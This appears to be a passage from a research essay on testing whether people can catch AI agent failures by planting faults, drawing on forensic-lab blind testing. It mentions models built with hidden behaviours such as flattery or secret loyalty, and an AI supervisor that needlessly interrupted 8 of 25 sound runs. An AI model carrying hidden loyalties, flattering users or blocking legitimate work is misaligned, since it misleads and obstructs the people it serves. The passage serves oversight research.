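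A larger collection of models would at least let people play more than once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. So far they have tested only AI auditors on them. People could practise on seven of the behaviours and then look for the other seven, with some unaltered models mixed in to count false alarms. This would be cheaper than a trial at work but still a quasi-transfer test, because an auditor in a game is looking for a fault from the start.

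### Are planted failures a fair test?

Planted failures may look artificial, as some of the bomb images projected into airport X-rays do. Careful preparation can largely solve this problem. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, mixes mock cases into its analysts' real work. A separate quality department studied what the police normally send, then copied the packaging and the wording of requests, invented suspects and delivered the evidence through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 mock cases. Analysts completed 901 and discovered that 51 were tests, although others may have had suspicions they didn't report. For an AI trial, a separate team could similarly match the planted failures to the agent's usual phrasing and timing.

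Staff may also learn that tests are under way. An employer should probably tell them in advance anyway, without giving dates, since secret testing could damage their trust. If all four groups get the same notice, the comparison between them remains fair, though everyone may be more careful than usual and the benefit of training may look smaller or larger than it otherwise would. People still perform differently when they don't know which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors, both misses and false alarms, on samples they took for real cases than on declared tests.

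The danger of planting faults in live work is easier to control. The screen can show a developer a command that wipes a database while the system runs nothing, whatever the developer decides. The Houston laboratory takes similar precautions. Its mock fingerprint cases involve only property and nonviolent crimes, because analysts search those prints in the local database and not in the state or federal ones. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that the laboratory also keeps mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics network. An AI trial would also need someone on call to stop a developer from shutting down a real service because of an invented leak.

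Recorded work avoids even that risk. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays recorded runs of AI agents to AI supervisors and scores the supervisors on both the damage they prevent and their false alarms. One supervisor interrupted 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded. Human overseers could do the same task, but they would know that nothing was at stake.

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can only plant failures they have already imagined. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because its makers design it to work out for itself how to do many different tasks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that its planted errors may not match the mix of errors in real papers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about tools for examining models, which may help find implanted behaviours but not ones that arise naturally.

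Researchers can reduce this problem by having one team write the exercise and another write the test, without either team seeing the other's list of failures. The test can also recreate real incidents that came to light only after the exercise was finished. These failures are new to both trainers and trainees, although someone has already discovered them.

Researchers could study real incidents retrospectively instead of planting failures. Many companies could log who approved each action. When a customer, an audit or a newer automated checker later exposes a failure, researchers could look up who approved the action and whether that person had already done the exercise. They could then compare missed failures per thousand approvals for people with and without the training, and count false alarms from the same logs.

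If employees choose when to train, the careful ones may go first and make the exercise look effective. A company that cannot train everyone at once could remove this bias by randomly assigning the order. Collecting enough incidents would still take a long time, and the study would miss any failure that nobody discovered.
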